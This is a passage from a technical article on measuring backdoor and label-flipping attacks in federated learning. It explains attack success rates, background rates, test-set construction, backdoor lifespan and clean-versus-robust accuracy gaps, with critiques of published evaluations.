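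Papers differ on whether to count samples from the target class when computing ASR. *Robust Federated Learning with Attack-Adaptive Aggregation* (2021) divides by all attacked samples and states that the ideal ASR is as low as the target class's share of those samples. This convention is legitimate if readers know about it, but its figures cannot go in the same table as figures that exclude the target class. *Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation* (2025) describes adding a trigger to "all test samples" so that the model assigns them to the trigger's target class. Taken literally, that would include samples already in that class. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* excludes the target class and gives as its reason that including it inflates the ASR.

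Readers can correct a published figure if they know π and r:

ASR = (measured rate − π·r) / (1 − π)

Papers rarely report r. If the backdoor is weak, the model's clean accuracy on the target class is a reasonable estimate of r. If the backdoor is strong, r will be close to 1, because the trigger also pushes images of birds towards the label "bird".

### The background rate

Even with the target class left out, the ASR often cannot reach zero, because a model trained without any attack still makes mistakes. The ASR of such a model is the background rate.

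Dey and Islam measured this rate for FLIP, an attack that changes training labels but not the images. They trained a classifier on correct labels, put the trigger on 1,000 test images of the class under attack, and counted how many the classifier still assigned to the target class. It classified 1 of 1,000 trucks as deer (a rate of 0.001) and 61 of 1,000 dogs as cats (0.061). Dey and Islam trained their models centrally, but the measurement works the same way for a federated model.

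For dogs and cats, an ASR of 7% after a defence is therefore less than one percentage point above the rate for a model trained without an attack, so the attack may have no remaining effect. For trucks and deer, the same ASR is 70 times the background rate, so most of those errors must come from the attack.

In *Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026), ten federated learning clients fine-tuned the last layer of a model that sorts sketches into ten classes. The attackers wanted sketches with a small white pattern in the corner to be classified as donuts. Without an attack, the model trained with plain averaging classified 19 of the 4,500 sketches with the pattern (0.42%) as donuts. With one malicious client, the count was 33 (0.73%). Each figure comes from a single run, and two runs without an attacker, one with plain averaging and the other with FLTrust, already differed by two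 sketches, so an extra 14 is weak evidence of a backdoor. The rate of 21.87% with three malicious clients is strong evidence.

The background rate is most useful for judging defences that appear to have worked. With three malicious clients, FLTrust reduced the ASR from 21.87% to 1.76%, but its background rate was 0.47%. About 79 sketches therefore went to the donut class, compared with the 21 expected from the background rate. FLTrust made the backdoor much weaker but probably did not remove it.

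The baseline should come from the same aggregation rule, because a less accurate model makes more errors even without an attack. In Shejwalkar and colleagues' comparison without attackers, Krum reached 46.9% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and plain averaging reached 86.6%. If the errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, Krum would send about 6% of inputs to any given target class by accident, compared with 1.5% for plain averaging. An ASR of 6% would be a warning sign under plain averaging, but under Krum, accidental errors alone could explain it. Real errors aren't spread evenly, as the dogs and cats show, so the baseline has to be measured.

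The evaluator also has to include the trigger when measuring the baseline, because the trigger can cause errors even in a model trained without an attacker. A patch can cover a part of the image needed for classification, and sunglasses can cause the model to mistake one face for another. If the evaluator leaves the trigger out of the baseline, the comparison wrongly attributes these errors to the attack.

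### Averaging over inputs, classes and rounds

The ASR formula above gives every input equal weight, so common classes count for more. *Checkerboard* (2026), a paper on trigger design, instead computes the rate separately for each source class (the true class of the triggered inputs) and then averages these rates. With C classes in total:

average over inputs = Σ_c n_c · ASR_c / Σ_c n_c

average over source classes = (1/(C − 1)) Σ_c ASR_c

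Here n_c is the number of test inputs in source class c, ASR_c is the rate for that class, and the sums leave out the target class. The two averages are the same when the source classes are equally common, as they are in CIFAR-10's test set.

The average over inputs and the average over source classes can differ greatly on some datasets. Suppose an intrusion detector's test set contains 9,000 flows from flooding attacks and 1,000 from break-ins, and a trigger makes 2% of the floods and 80% of the break-ins look normal. The average over inputs is 9.8%, and the average over source classes is 41%. The lower figure is the share of hostile traffic expected to get through if attackers use the trigger on the same mix of traffic. But an attacker whose trigger works on break-ins will use it on break-ins, so the per-class rates are more informative for security than either average.

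The same problem arises with attacks on a single source class. *STAR-FL* has attackers put a trigger on photos of dogs and label them as horses, and it computes the ASR over dogs alone. If that backdoor worked on every dog and on nothing else, an evaluator who averaged over all nine non-target classes would report 11%. But a rate measured only on dogs doesn't show whether the trigger also works on cats.

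The choice of target class can matter just as much. Zhao and colleagues repeated each attack on a satellite-image dataset with each class in turn as the target. Almost all the attacks had their highest ASR when the target was the most common class. An ASR measured on a single target can therefore be much higher or lower than the attack's average across targets.

Averaging the ASR over targets can make an attack look partly successful when the attacker has no real choice over the model's answer. If a trigger makes the model give the same answer to every input, whichever target the attacker chose, the ASR is 100% for one target and 0% for the rest, so the average over C targets is 1/C. In Zhao and colleagues' results, an attack called BAEVFL scored 33.33% on a dataset with three classes and 5.56% on one with 18, which are 1/3 and 1/18. A trigger with no effect would also score 1/C if the target-class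 inputs were left in the count.

ASR also changes from round to round. Dao and colleagues report the average over the last 30 rounds of the attack and the highest value in any round. The maximum is useful as a worst case, but it is biased upwards for the same reason as the best round's clean accuracy. A single late value can instead understate ASR. With five malicious clients, Perifanis and Pavlidis measured an ASR of 31.27% in the 50th and last round, up from 27.31% in the 40th, so the final figure partly reflects when they stopped training.

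### Poisoned inputs without an artificial trigger

A label-flipping attack doesn't alter the images, so T(x) = x and the poisoned test set consists of ordinary images from the source class. Perifanis and Pavlidis also had attackers relabel circles as donuts. Their ASR for this attack is the share of 500 unaltered circles that the model classifies as donuts. The background rate is 0.60%, or three circles.

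These circles are also part of the clean test set, which ties ASR to clean accuracy. If the source class makes up a share p of that set, then

fall in clean accuracy ≈ p · (ASR − background rate)

as long as the attack does no other damage and the newly flipped inputs were previously correct. With p = 0.1 and three malicious clients, the ASR was 12.60%, so the formula predicts a fall of 1.2 points. The actual fall was 1.14 points. When all ten clients were malicious, the ASR was 97.80%, and clean accuracy fell by 9.70 points, against a predicted 9.72. The pixel-pattern backdoor had no such link: with all ten clients malicious it reached an ASR of 54.71% but cost only 0.80 points of clean accuracy.

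The number of malicious clients was a poor predictor of the label-flipping ASR. With five of the ten clients malicious, the ASR stayed at 0.60%, because those five happened to hold only 21% of the circles. The three malicious clients that raised it to 12.60% held 64% of the circles.

For attacks that combine a trigger with one source class, an ASR of 95% could come from a backdoor or from plain label flipping. Accuracy on unaltered inputs from that class, which *STAR-FL* reports as base class accuracy, helps tell the two apart. If the model classifies dogs with the trigger as horses but still recognises ordinary dogs, it contains a backdoor. If it classifies all dogs as horses, the trigger is irrelevant and the attack has worked as label flipping.

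If the trigger is a natural feature, the evaluator cannot stamp it onto existing images. In Nguyen and colleagues' example, where a model classifies green cars as frogs, the poisoned test set has to consist of real photos of green cars held out of training.

*Attack of the Tails* (Wang et al., 2020) introduced edge-case attacks, which go further by using inputs that hardly ever appear in honest clients' data, such as planes in one airline's colours labelled as trucks. Few honest updates therefore correct the attacker's label. Such inputs are just as rare in a standard test set, so evaluators usually collect them separately and may have only a small sample. With 100 images, an ASR near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points.

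The background rate may be high for edge-case attacks, because unusual inputs are harder to classify than ordinary ones and even an unpoisoned model may get many of them wrong. Comparing edge-case figures with those for other attacks is therefore risky. *SoK* (2025), a benchmark of federated poisoning attacks and defences, reports both clean accuracy and ASR for many attacks. In one of its settings, with handwritten digits and IID clients, the average ASR over its defences was 21.1% for label flipping, 50.1% for BadNets (a backdoor with a pixel patch) and 70.7% for the edge-case attack. *SoK* tested the edge-case attack on a different kind of input, so these figures alone do not establish that it is the hardest to stop, though it may well be.

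### Building the test set

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, follow a simple procedure. They leave the clean test set as it is, stamp a white square of 3 × 3 pixels onto copies of the test images from outside the target class, and count how many copies the model assigns to the target class. They trained their models centrally, but the same steps work for a global model:

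1. Set the test inputs aside before any training, and keep them out of the attackers' data as well as the honest clients'.
2. Remove the inputs that belong to the target class, or keep only the source class if the attack has one.
3. Add the trigger to the raw input, exactly as the attacker did in training, and only then resize, crop and normalise it.
4. Keep the true labels, and count the target label, the true label and all other answers separately.
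5. Repeat the count on a model trained with the same aggregation rule but no attack, to get the background rate.

Step 1 is harder when the model was pretrained. Perifanis and Pavlidis warn that 79.8% of their evaluation images, including 403 of the 500 circles, had been used to train the model before the federated stage began. They point out that circles the model has already seen may be harder to flip than new ones. Their label-flipping ASR may therefore be too low. This is less of a problem for comparisons between their own runs, since every run used the same images.

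Step 3 can change the result. Normalisation subtracts an average brightness from each pixel and divides by a standard deviation. For the MNIST handwritten digits, the usual values are 0.1307 and 0.3081 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, so a white pixel becomes about 2.8. If a script adds the trigger after normalisation and writes the value 1, it produces a mid-grey pixel with a brightness of 0.44. A model that learned to respond to a white square may ignore a grey one, in which case the ASR comes out too low. If the script writes 255 instead, the trigger is far brighter than any pixel in an image file can be, and the ASR may come out too high.

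Cropping can remove a trigger. Perifanis and Pavlidis enlarge each sketch from 28 pixels across to 256 and then keep the central 224, which cuts off 1.75 of the original pixels on every side. A one-pixel-wide trigger at the edge would never reach the model. An evaluator who added the trigger after cropping would measure a backdoor that nobody could activate with a real input file. Published results do contain evaluation mistakes. Dao and colleagues found that bugs in the official code of several attacks had inflated the reported results.

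When several attackers split a trigger, the evaluator also has to decide whether to test with the full trigger or a single piece. In the distributed backdoor attack (DBA), each malicious client trains on a different piece. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* measures DBA's ASR with the full trigger. Testing with a single piece would measure a different quantity and would probably give a lower figure.

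### Who can compute these figures

All of this requires the evaluator to know the trigger and the target class. Researchers know both because they carried out the attack themselves, but the operator of a real server does not. In Dey and Islam's study, for instance, the defender doesn't know what the trigger looks like or which classes are involved, and gets no sign that an attack has taken place. In a federation, the operator also cannot look at the training data for clues.

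Without the trigger, the operator cannot compute T(x), and so cannot compute ASR or robust accuracy. An operator with some clean data can measure clean accuracy and test triggers known from the literature, but a low ASR on those triggers does not show that the model resists untested ones.

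## How to interpret a rise in accuracy on poisoned data

Suppose a federated model's reported accuracy on poisoned data rises from 40% to 60%. If the figure is an attack success rate (ASR), scored against the attacker's labels, the rise normally means the attack is working better. If it is robust accuracy, scored against the true labels, the rise normally means the model resists the attack better.

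The shares of triggered inputs that receive the target label and the true label can also rise together. Early in training, a model might give the target label to 10% of triggered inputs, the true label to 30% and another wrong label to 60%. Later, the shares might be 35%, 55% and 10%. The backdoor has become stronger and the classifier has become better, so a paper that reported only one of the first two shares would show only one of these changes.

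### When the attacker changed only some of the labels

Some poisoned test sets contain both kinds of label. This happens if an evaluator holds out part of a malicious client's data after the attacker has altered it. In the backdoor experiments of Perifanis and Pavlidis, for example, malicious clients put the trigger on 20% of their training sketches and relabelled those as donuts, but left the other 80% unchanged.

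Let ρ be the share of examples whose labels the attacker changed, a the model's accuracy on the correctly labelled examples, and b the share of the changed examples to which the model gives the changed label. Then

measured accuracy = (1 − ρ)·a + ρ·b

With ρ = 0.2, a rise from 0.73 could come about in two opposite ways.

| | a | b | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.730 |
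| The attack gains ground | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.780 |
| The model improves | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.764 |

The successful attack produces the larger rise. At this value of ρ, four extra points of agreement with the attacker add as much to the score as one extra point of real accuracy.

A single score cannot separate a from b, but a score above 1 − ρ, or 80% here, shows that the model gives some of the attacker's labels. A perfect model has a = 1 and b = 0, so it scores exactly 1 − ρ. If the score is higher, b must be at least (measured accuracy − (1 − ρ)) / ρ. A score of 90% would mean that the model agrees with at least half of the changed labels. Reporting a and b separately solves the problem, but it requires a record of the labels that the attacker changed.

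### Other reasons for a rise

Accuracy on poisoned data rises when a model gets better at classification in general. If its accuracy on the same inputs without the trigger rises by a similar amount, the model may be no more resistant to the trigger than before.

ASR rises if the model predicts the target label more often for all inputs. In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a simple pixel-patch backdoor with and without defences. With no defence, ASR was 9.43% and clean accuracy was 93.46%. Under Krum, ASR was higher, at 22.76%, but clean accuracy was only 43.79%, so some of the 22.76% may come from ordinary errors rather than the backdoor.

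If the errors were spread evenly, they would account for only about 6 points. But on non-IID data, the one client whose update Krum keeps may have only a few classes, so the errors could easily be concentrated on the target. The published figures aren't enough to tell whether they were.

**The trigger may be different.** Tusar and Sazid changed only the strength of a trigger that adds a fixed amount to some features of network traffic. With plain averaging, the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 0.40 at strength 0.5 to about 1.0 at strength 2. With their own defence, RepGuard, it rose from 0.10 to about 1.0 over the same range. Performance on clean traffic barely changed. Two papers that use different strengths can therefore report very different ASRs for equally vulnerable models.

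A change of trigger is harder to spot when the attacker keeps optimising the trigger during training. Dao and colleagues found that such triggers reached an ASR of up to 60% on CIFAR-10 before the attacker had poisoned anything. These triggers exploit features that the model learned from honest data, so poisoning may account for only 40 points of a later ASR of 100%. To find out what changed, an evaluator can test the old and new triggers on both the old and new models. If the new trigger works equally well on both models, the rise comes from a better trigger rather than a stronger backdoor.

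Accuracy on poisoned data can be inflated if the test set includes images from the attacker's training data, because a model can memorise the attacker's labels for those images without learning a trigger that works on new ones. Suppose 300 of 1,000 test images were also in the attacker's training data, and the attack works on all 300 but on only 10% of the rest. The measured attack success rate (ASR) would be 37%, more than three times the rate on new images. The Neurotoxin evaluation used the same dataset for poisoned training and testing, so its ASR may be inflated in this way.

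Robust accuracy can rise because the attacker supplies inputs that honest clients rarely have. Suppose few honest clients have photos taken at night, while a malicious client has thousands. It labels the stop signs in these photos as speed limits but labels everything else correctly. The global model may then get better at night photos in general, and its robust accuracy on a night-time test set could rise after the attacker joins. A fair comparison would keep this client and its photos but correct the wrong labels.

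### Why a weak classifier can have a low ASR

A falling ASR is just as ambiguous, because a model that has learned little may not have learned the backdoor either. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a method for cleaning poisoned training data, compares defences on CIFAR-10 in ordinary centralised training. The FLARE defence had the lowest ASR on three of the four backdoor attacks, but its clean accuracy was between 46% and 55%, compared with 93% to 95% for the SAGE method. SAGE had an ASR of 27% to 46% on those three attacks, so neither defence offers both a usable classifier and good protection.

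Dao and colleagues' results for the robust learning rate (RLR) call for similar caution. This aggregation rule can reverse the server's step for a parameter, depending on the signs of the clients' updates. On FEMNIST, a fixed-pattern backdoor had an attack success rate of 0.2% with RLR and 65.2% with plain averaging. In separate accuracy tests without an attacker, however, models trained from scratch reached 27.9% with RLR and 74.8% with plain averaging. The attack tests started from a model pretrained with plain averaging, so the attacked RLR model may have had a clean accuracy above 27.9%. Still, without the same model's clean accuracy, the 0.2% is not enough to show that RLR is a useful defense.

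A model with low accuracy can still have a high ASR. FoolsGold, which gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble each other, scored 10.2% in the same accuracy tests, but the FEMNIST backdoor worked 98.3% of the time against it. But Tusar and Sazid attribute one low ASR under plain averaging to a weak classifier.

One way to reduce the influence of general accuracy is to count only inputs that the model classifies correctly before the evaluator adds the trigger, as *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) does:

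conditional ASR = (inputs classified correctly without the trigger and as the target with it) / (inputs classified correctly without the trigger)

Testing each model only on the inputs it already classifies correctly excludes mistakes that it was making anyway. But models then face different test sets. A model with 46% accuracy is tested on fewer than half of the inputs, and probably the easier ones. For comparisons between models, the inputs that all of them classify correctly would make a fairer test set.

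### A rise that the attack does explain

Perifanis and Pavlidis's experiments from October 2026 are a useful case because their published figures rule out most of the alternative interpretations. They first trained a sketch classifier centrally on drawings from the online game Quick, Draw!, reaching 97.50% test accuracy. Ten clients with non-IID data then trained only the last layer (12,810 of the model's 970,762 parameters) for 50 rounds with plain averaging. The malicious clients followed the protocol and altered only their data, using a white 32-pixel pattern as the trigger.

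| Malicious clients | Share of all training sketches with the trigger (%) | ASR (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.42 | 97.64 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.73 | 97.64 |
| 3 | 6.8 | 21.87 | 97.34 |
| 5 | 10.0 | 31.27 | 97.10 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 54.71 | 96.84 |

Every run used the same trigger and the same test sketches. No test sketch came from a client, so the attackers' training examples could not reappear in the test. Clean accuracy fell slightly, so a better classifier cannot explain the rise in accuracy on poisoned data.

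A general tendency to label sketches as donuts cannot explain the rise either. With five malicious clients, the model made 145 mistakes on the 5,000 unaltered sketches, so it mislabeled at most 145 of them as donuts. With the trigger added, it mislabeled 1,407 as donuts. The trigger therefore changed the model's label to "donut" on at least 1,262 sketches. The same trigger had little effect on the model trained without an attack.

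It is less clear which aspect of the attack matters most, because the share of triggered sketches, the number of malicious clients and their weight in the average all grew together. Perifanis and Pavlidis also drew new malicious clients for each run, so the group of five does not contain the group of three. Their label-flipping runs are more informative, because in those runs the three clients with most of the circles did more damage than the five with few.

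The figures might also be higher in a federation that trains the whole model. Here the attackers could change only the last layer, so the backdoor had to rely on features the rest of the model already computed. Perifanis and Pavlidis consider this harder for the attacker than training from scratch.

### The smallest change a test set can show

With N test inputs, the attack success rate (ASR) changes in steps of 1/N. Perifanis and Pavlidis measured label flipping on 500 circles, so each circle changes the ASR by 0.2 percentage points. With one malicious client, the ASR stayed at the background rate of 0.60%, but this does not prove that the attack had no effect. An attack that flips one circle in 1,000 would flip an average of only 0.5 circles in a test set of this size. The backdoor test used 4,500 sketches, so each sketch changes its ASR by 0.022 percentage points.

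When two models are tested on the same inputs, only the inputs that one model gets right and the other gets wrong help to show which is more accurate. If each of these differences were equally likely to favor either model, five would all favor the same model about 6% of the time, and six about 3%. By the usual 5% standard, the smallest convincing rise is therefore six inputs, provided that no input changes from right to wrong. Six inputs are 1.2 percentage points of accuracy in a test set of 500 and 0.13 points in one of 4,500.

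This calculation treats the two trained models as fixed and does not account for variation between training runs, so even a rise that passes the test could be due to chance in a single run.

A measured ASR of zero is also uncertain. If none of N inputs gets the target label, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate is about 3/N, which is 0.6% for 500 inputs and 3% for a collection of 100 rare edge-case images.

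### Change over rounds

The final, highest and average ASR can give different impressions of the same run. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* tests its defence with up to five malicious clients among the ten in each round. With one attacker, the average ASR was 1.27% and the final value was 0.71%; with five, they were 8.15% and 14.32%. A final value above the average may mean that the backdoor was still growing or that the last round was unusually bad, and a plot of the ASR by round would show which.

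The ASR also depends on how long after the attack it is measured, because honest updates gradually weaken most backdoors. Dao and colleagues therefore report a backdoor's lifespan, the number of rounds after the attack ends for which the ASR stays above 50%. They attacked a CIFAR-10 model with a fixed pixel pattern for 300 rounds, then trained it for another 300 without attackers.

| Rule | Average ASR, last 30 rounds of attack (%) | Highest ASR (%) | Lifespan (rounds) |
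|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 58.2 | 70.5 | 263 |
| Median | 59.5 | 90.9 | 6 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6 | 94.6 | 20 |
| RLR | 11.3 | 100.0 | 97 |
| Krum | 5.1 | 20.2 | 0 |

The median and plain averaging are about equally good on average ASR, but the median is clearly worse on highest ASR and far better on lifespan.

RLR's row is stranger. Its ASR averaged 11.3% over the last 30 rounds of the attack, so it can have exceeded 50% in at most six of them, yet the lifespan is 97 rounds. The ASR must therefore have been high for much of the time after the attackers had stopped. An unstable model that sometimes gives almost every input the target label would produce this pattern, but so would a backdoor that honest training happened to revive.

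Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, define lifespan formally for a related setting in which trainers take turns to update one model:

lifespan = t_decay − t_end, where t_decay is the first step after t_end at which ASR < α

Here t_end is the last step of the attack and α is a threshold that the evaluator chooses. The decline is described by the proportion of the ASR that remains after each honest step. If the ASR starts at 80% and falls by 2% of its value per step, it drops below 50% after 24 steps and below 25% after 58.

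In practice, the ASR falls towards the background rate, not zero. If the background rate is 22% and the excess over it shrinks by 2% per round, the ASR takes 147 rounds to fall below 25% and never falls below 20%. A threshold near the background rate can make an ordinary error rate look like a permanent backdoor.

This is a problem for the most detailed durability study here, *STAIN-FL* (Kaur, Mohan and colleagues, 2026). *STAIN-FL* simulates four organisations that jointly train a detector of crimes and other anomalies in surveillance video. One malicious organisation relabels its dark anomalous videos as normal, so that low light becomes the trigger. It confines its update to the parameters that normally change least, hoping that honest clients will not overwrite them. The attack starts in round 50 of 1,000 and is either continuous or intermittent ("sparse").

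Kaur and colleagues measure what happens afterwards in three ways:

- the number of rounds until the ASR falls below a threshold and stays there
- the number of rounds until the ASR stops fluctuating, meaning that its standard deviation over ten rounds drops below a set tolerance
- the total number of rounds with an ASR above a threshold, whether or not they are consecutive

Under plain averaging, continuous attacks had a higher peak ASR than sparse ones (77.1% against 56.7%). The abstract presents sparse attacks as more worrying because their ASR is above 25% for an average of 336 rounds after the attack. This figure counts every round above 25%, whether or not the rounds are consecutive. By the first measure, the time until the ASR stabilises below 25%, sparse attacks took an average of 120 rounds. If the ASR had stayed below 25% from then on, the total could not have exceeded 120. The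 ASR therefore kept crossing the threshold long after it had "stabilised", presumably because the first measure uses a smoothed curve.

The evidence that sparse attacks last longer is weak. On average, they took 120 rounds to settle below 25%, compared with 82 for continuous attacks, but the difference comes from one of the five settings for the share of parameters the attacker uses. In that setting, sparse attacks took 250 rounds and continuous attacks took 53. Across the other four, the averages were 88 for sparse attacks and 89 for continuous ones. Sparse attacks settled sooner on average under FedProx, a variant of plain averaging that discourages clients from moving far from the global model.

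Kaur and colleagues also do not compare their thresholds with the ASR of a detector trained without an attack. Such a detector would miss some crimes in dark footage, and if it missed about a fifth of them, an ASR that never settles below 20% would not be evidence of a surviving backdoor. The test set contains only 190 anomalous videos, and only the dark ones count towards the ASR, so a single video changes it by at least half a percentage point.

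Optimised triggers make this problem worse because they may work even on a model that nobody has poisoned. With IBA, Dao and colleagues' attack that uses a trained trigger generator, accuracy on poisoned data stayed above 50% for all 299 measured rounds under seven of eight aggregation rules on CIFAR-10. But if such a trigger can reach 60% on an unpoisoned model, accuracy may stay above 50% even after the backdoor is gone. Wang and colleagues report that their own optimised trigger kept working for more than 1,000 rounds after they removed the attackers in round 400. How much of that is due to a durable backdoor depends on how well the same trigger works on a model trained without an attack.

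### Controls that separate the explanations

A run without the attack gives the background rate, which *Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling* (2022) reports as the "ASR-Baseline". To support a claim that the attack's effect lasts, the evaluator should measure the attacked and unattacked runs at the same rounds, because the background rate can change as training continues.

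Scoring the same predictions against both the attacker's labels and the true labels shows whether the model gives triggered inputs the attacker's label, the correct label or some other label. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) does this for a model that identifies engine faults. On clean data, the fault scores stayed close to those of an honest federation under every aggregation rule. The attack showed only in the attack success rate (ASR) and in the F1 score on triggered inputs, which measures agreement with the true labels by combining missed faults and false alarms. If the ASR rises while agreement with the true labels falls, the attack is probably changing correct predictions to the attacker's label. If agreement falls but the ASR doesn't change, the model is making other mistakes.

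A confusion matrix gives the most detail because it counts how many inputs of each true class receive each label. The evaluator needs one matrix for the inputs with the trigger and one for the same inputs without it. Two invented models, each with an ASR of 30% on 900 photos of things other than birds, illustrate why.

| Photos labelled "bird" | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
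| Backdoored model | 9 | 270 |
| Damaged model that favours "bird" | 261 | 270 |

The trigger adds 261 birds in the backdoored model and only 9 in the damaged one. Some of the added birds might also appear in a model trained without an attack, if the trigger hides part of the picture, for instance. Subtracting that effect gives

effect of the attack on the trigger = (A₁ − A₀) − (U₁ − U₀)

where A and U are the target-label rates of the attacked and unattacked models, and the subscripts 1 and 0 mean with and without the trigger.

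Label flipping has no trigger to remove, so the evaluator compares the attacked model's confusion matrix with the unattacked model's. If the attacked model labels more circles as "donut" and its predictions for the other classes are unchanged, label flipping is the likely cause. If it also labels more squares, stars and clouds as "donut", it has become biased towards "donut" in general.

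## What the gap between clean and poisoned accuracy means

A model that labels 92% of clean photos correctly, but only 10% of the same photos once they carry the trigger, loses 82 percentage points to the trigger. This loss is the gap:

gap = A − R

The gap is A − R, where A is clean accuracy and R is robust accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that get their true label. It measures how much one model's accuracy drops when the trigger is added to its inputs. Attack impact is the difference in clean accuracy between a model trained without the attack and one trained with it. An untargeted attack that cuts clean accuracy from 92% to 40% has an attack impact of 52 points but need not create any gap, while a well-hidden backdoor creates a large gap with almost no attack impact.

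Because R leaves out inputs from the target class, A should leave them out too. Suppose a model scores 92% overall but only 60% on the target class, which makes up a tenth of the test set. Its accuracy on the other classes is then 95.6%. Using the overall figure for A would understate the gap by 3.6 points.

### Why clean accuracy minus ASR is not a gap

Clean accuracy counts predictions that match the true label, while the attack success rate (ASR), which papers often print next to it, counts predictions that match the attacker's label. Subtracting one from the other therefore does not give the share of inputs that the trigger harmed. A difference of zero could come from a model that scores 95% on both, which has a backdoor that nearly always works, or from one that scores 10% on both, which may only be guessing.

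With two classes, accuracy on poisoned data (R) equals 1 − ASR, where ASR is the attack success rate. The gap between clean accuracy (A) and R is therefore A + ASR − 1, which depends on the sum of the two published figures, A and ASR, rather than their difference. For the model with 95% on both, the gap is 90 points. With more than two classes, the model can also assign wrong labels other than the attacker's target, which can make the gap larger. A + ASR − 1 is then the smallest gap consistent with the two figures, provided that both cover the same inputs.

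### What the gap adds to robust accuracy

Robust accuracy alone does not show how much of a model's error comes from the trigger and how much from the model's general weakness. *RobustBlack* (2024), which studies attacks that alter inputs without poisoning the training, notes that robust accuracy depends on a model's initial accuracy as much as on its robustness.

Two models with the same robust accuracy of 60% can need different fixes. If one has a clean accuracy of 62%, the trigger lowers its accuracy by only 2 points, and it mainly needs better training. If the other has a clean accuracy of 92%, the trigger lowers its accuracy by 32 points, and better training on ordinary data may do little to help. The gap is therefore useful for working out what to fix, but much less useful for choosing a model.

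| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 92 | 10 | 82 |
| Defended | 86 | 80 | 6 |
| Useless | 10 | 10 | 0 |

A useless model has the smallest gap because it has no accuracy for the trigger to destroy. This happened in an experiment in *Venomancer* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), which tested a backdoor attack on CIFAR-10 whose trigger generator lets the attacker choose any of the ten classes as the target. Under plain averaging, clean accuracy was 68.48% and the attack success rate (ASR) was 88.08%. Under Weak DP, a defence that limits the size of updates and adds random noise, clean accuracy fell to 10.29% and ASR to 10.71%.

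Both Weak DP figures are about what random guessing would give with ten classes. The paper does not report robust accuracy, but a model that guesses would also score about 10% on that measure, leaving almost no gap. The paper concludes that the defences it tested, including Weak DP, do not work against the attack. That is fair in that nobody would use the resulting model, but the result doesn't show whether the backdoor would survive a smaller amount of noise that left the classifier usable.

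In *FL-CLEANER*, Ben Ghali, Coatrieux and Bellafqira (2025) tested a defence called FLAME on handwritten digits. With FLAME, a distributed backdoor attack had a success rate of 0.0%, but the model's clean accuracy was 9.8%. Labelling every image "0" would give exactly that accuracy, since 980 of the 10,000 standard test images are zeros. With the paper's own defence, the attack success rate was slightly higher, at 0.2%, but clean accuracy was 95.0%.

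Models with the same gap can differ greatly in accuracy. One with 86% clean and 80% robust accuracy has the same 6-point gap as one with 46% and 40%. Dividing the gap by clean accuracy gives the fraction of accuracy lost to the trigger, which is 7% for the better model and 13% for the worse one. But a useless model whose clean and robust accuracy are equally low still scores a perfect 0%.

### Subtracting the gap of an unattacked model

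Like the ASR, the gap includes errors that a trigger such as sunglasses would cause even in an unpoisoned model. To remove them, an evaluator can subtract the gap of a model trained without the attack:

corrected gap = (A₁ − R₁) − (A₀ − R₀)

The subscript 1 stands for the attacked model and 0 for the unattacked one. The two should otherwise be trained and tested in the same way. Suppose the unattacked model scores 92% on clean faces and 84% on faces with sunglasses, while the attacked model scores 91% and 70%. The gap is 8 points for the unattacked model and 21 for the attacked one, so the corrected gap is 13 points.

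The correction can be large for triggers that the attacker has optimised. Dao and colleagues found that such triggers reached an ASR of up to 60% before any poisoning, which implies a robust accuracy of at most 40% in that case. If clean accuracy was 90%, the unattacked model already had a gap of at least 50 points. The correction would then reduce a gap of 85 points after poisoning to 35 or less. The corrected gap measures what the poisoning added, but people who use the model are exposed to the full 85 points.

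In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) use a similar control to study how much clean accuracy centrally trained models lose when a backdoor defence is applied. They apply each defence to a poisoned model and to a "twin" trained with the same recipe, schedule and seed but with at most ten poisoned images, too few to install a backdoor. In one set of experiments on CIFAR-10, a defence called SAU lowered clean accuracy by 1.39 points in the poisoned models and by 2.70 points in the twins. Removing a backdoor therefore cannot be the main reason for the loss.

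Xu and colleagues report the accuracy that the poisoned model and its twin each lost during the defence, but they do not subtract one from the other because their poisoned models started about 2 points below the twins. That difference also makes the gap hard to interpret. Averaged over seven defences, the poisoned models lost 0.36 points more than the twins during the defence and finished 2.42 points below them. The data do not show how much of either figure comes from removing the backdoor.

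In the sunglasses example, the evaluator could likewise compare the two gaps, which differ by 13 points, or the two robust accuracies, which differ by 14. The 1-point difference between these results is the attack impact, which could be 20 points if the attack also damaged the classifier. Reporting all four accuracies lets readers make either comparison. Neither comparison identifies a useless model, because if a defence ruins the model with or without an attack, both gaps are zero.

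### Expected accuracy in use

Suppose that a share q of the inputs a model receives in use carry the trigger, and that these inputs otherwise resemble the clean ones. Its expected accuracy is then

expected accuracy = (1 − q)·A + q·R = A − q·(A − R)

The gap is the rate at which accuracy falls as triggered inputs become more common. Each additional percentage point of triggered inputs lowers the backdoored model's accuracy by 0.82 points and the defended model's by 0.06.

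| Share of triggered inputs | Backdoored (%) | Defended (%) | Useless (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.0 | 86.0 | 10.0 |
| 1% | 91.2 | 85.9 | 10.0 |
| 7.9% | 85.5 | 85.5 | 10.0 |
| 50% | 51.0 | 83.0 | 10.0 |

The useless model now ranks last, as it should. The other two tie when 92 − 82q = 86 − 6q, which gives q = 6/76, or about 7.9%. When q is below that, the backdoored model makes fewer errors overall, because it is 6 points more accurate on clean inputs.

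This treats all errors as equally bad, which is rarely true of errors that an attacker has arranged. If an error on a triggered input costs c times as much as one on a clean input, the models tie when

6·(1 − q) = c·70·q

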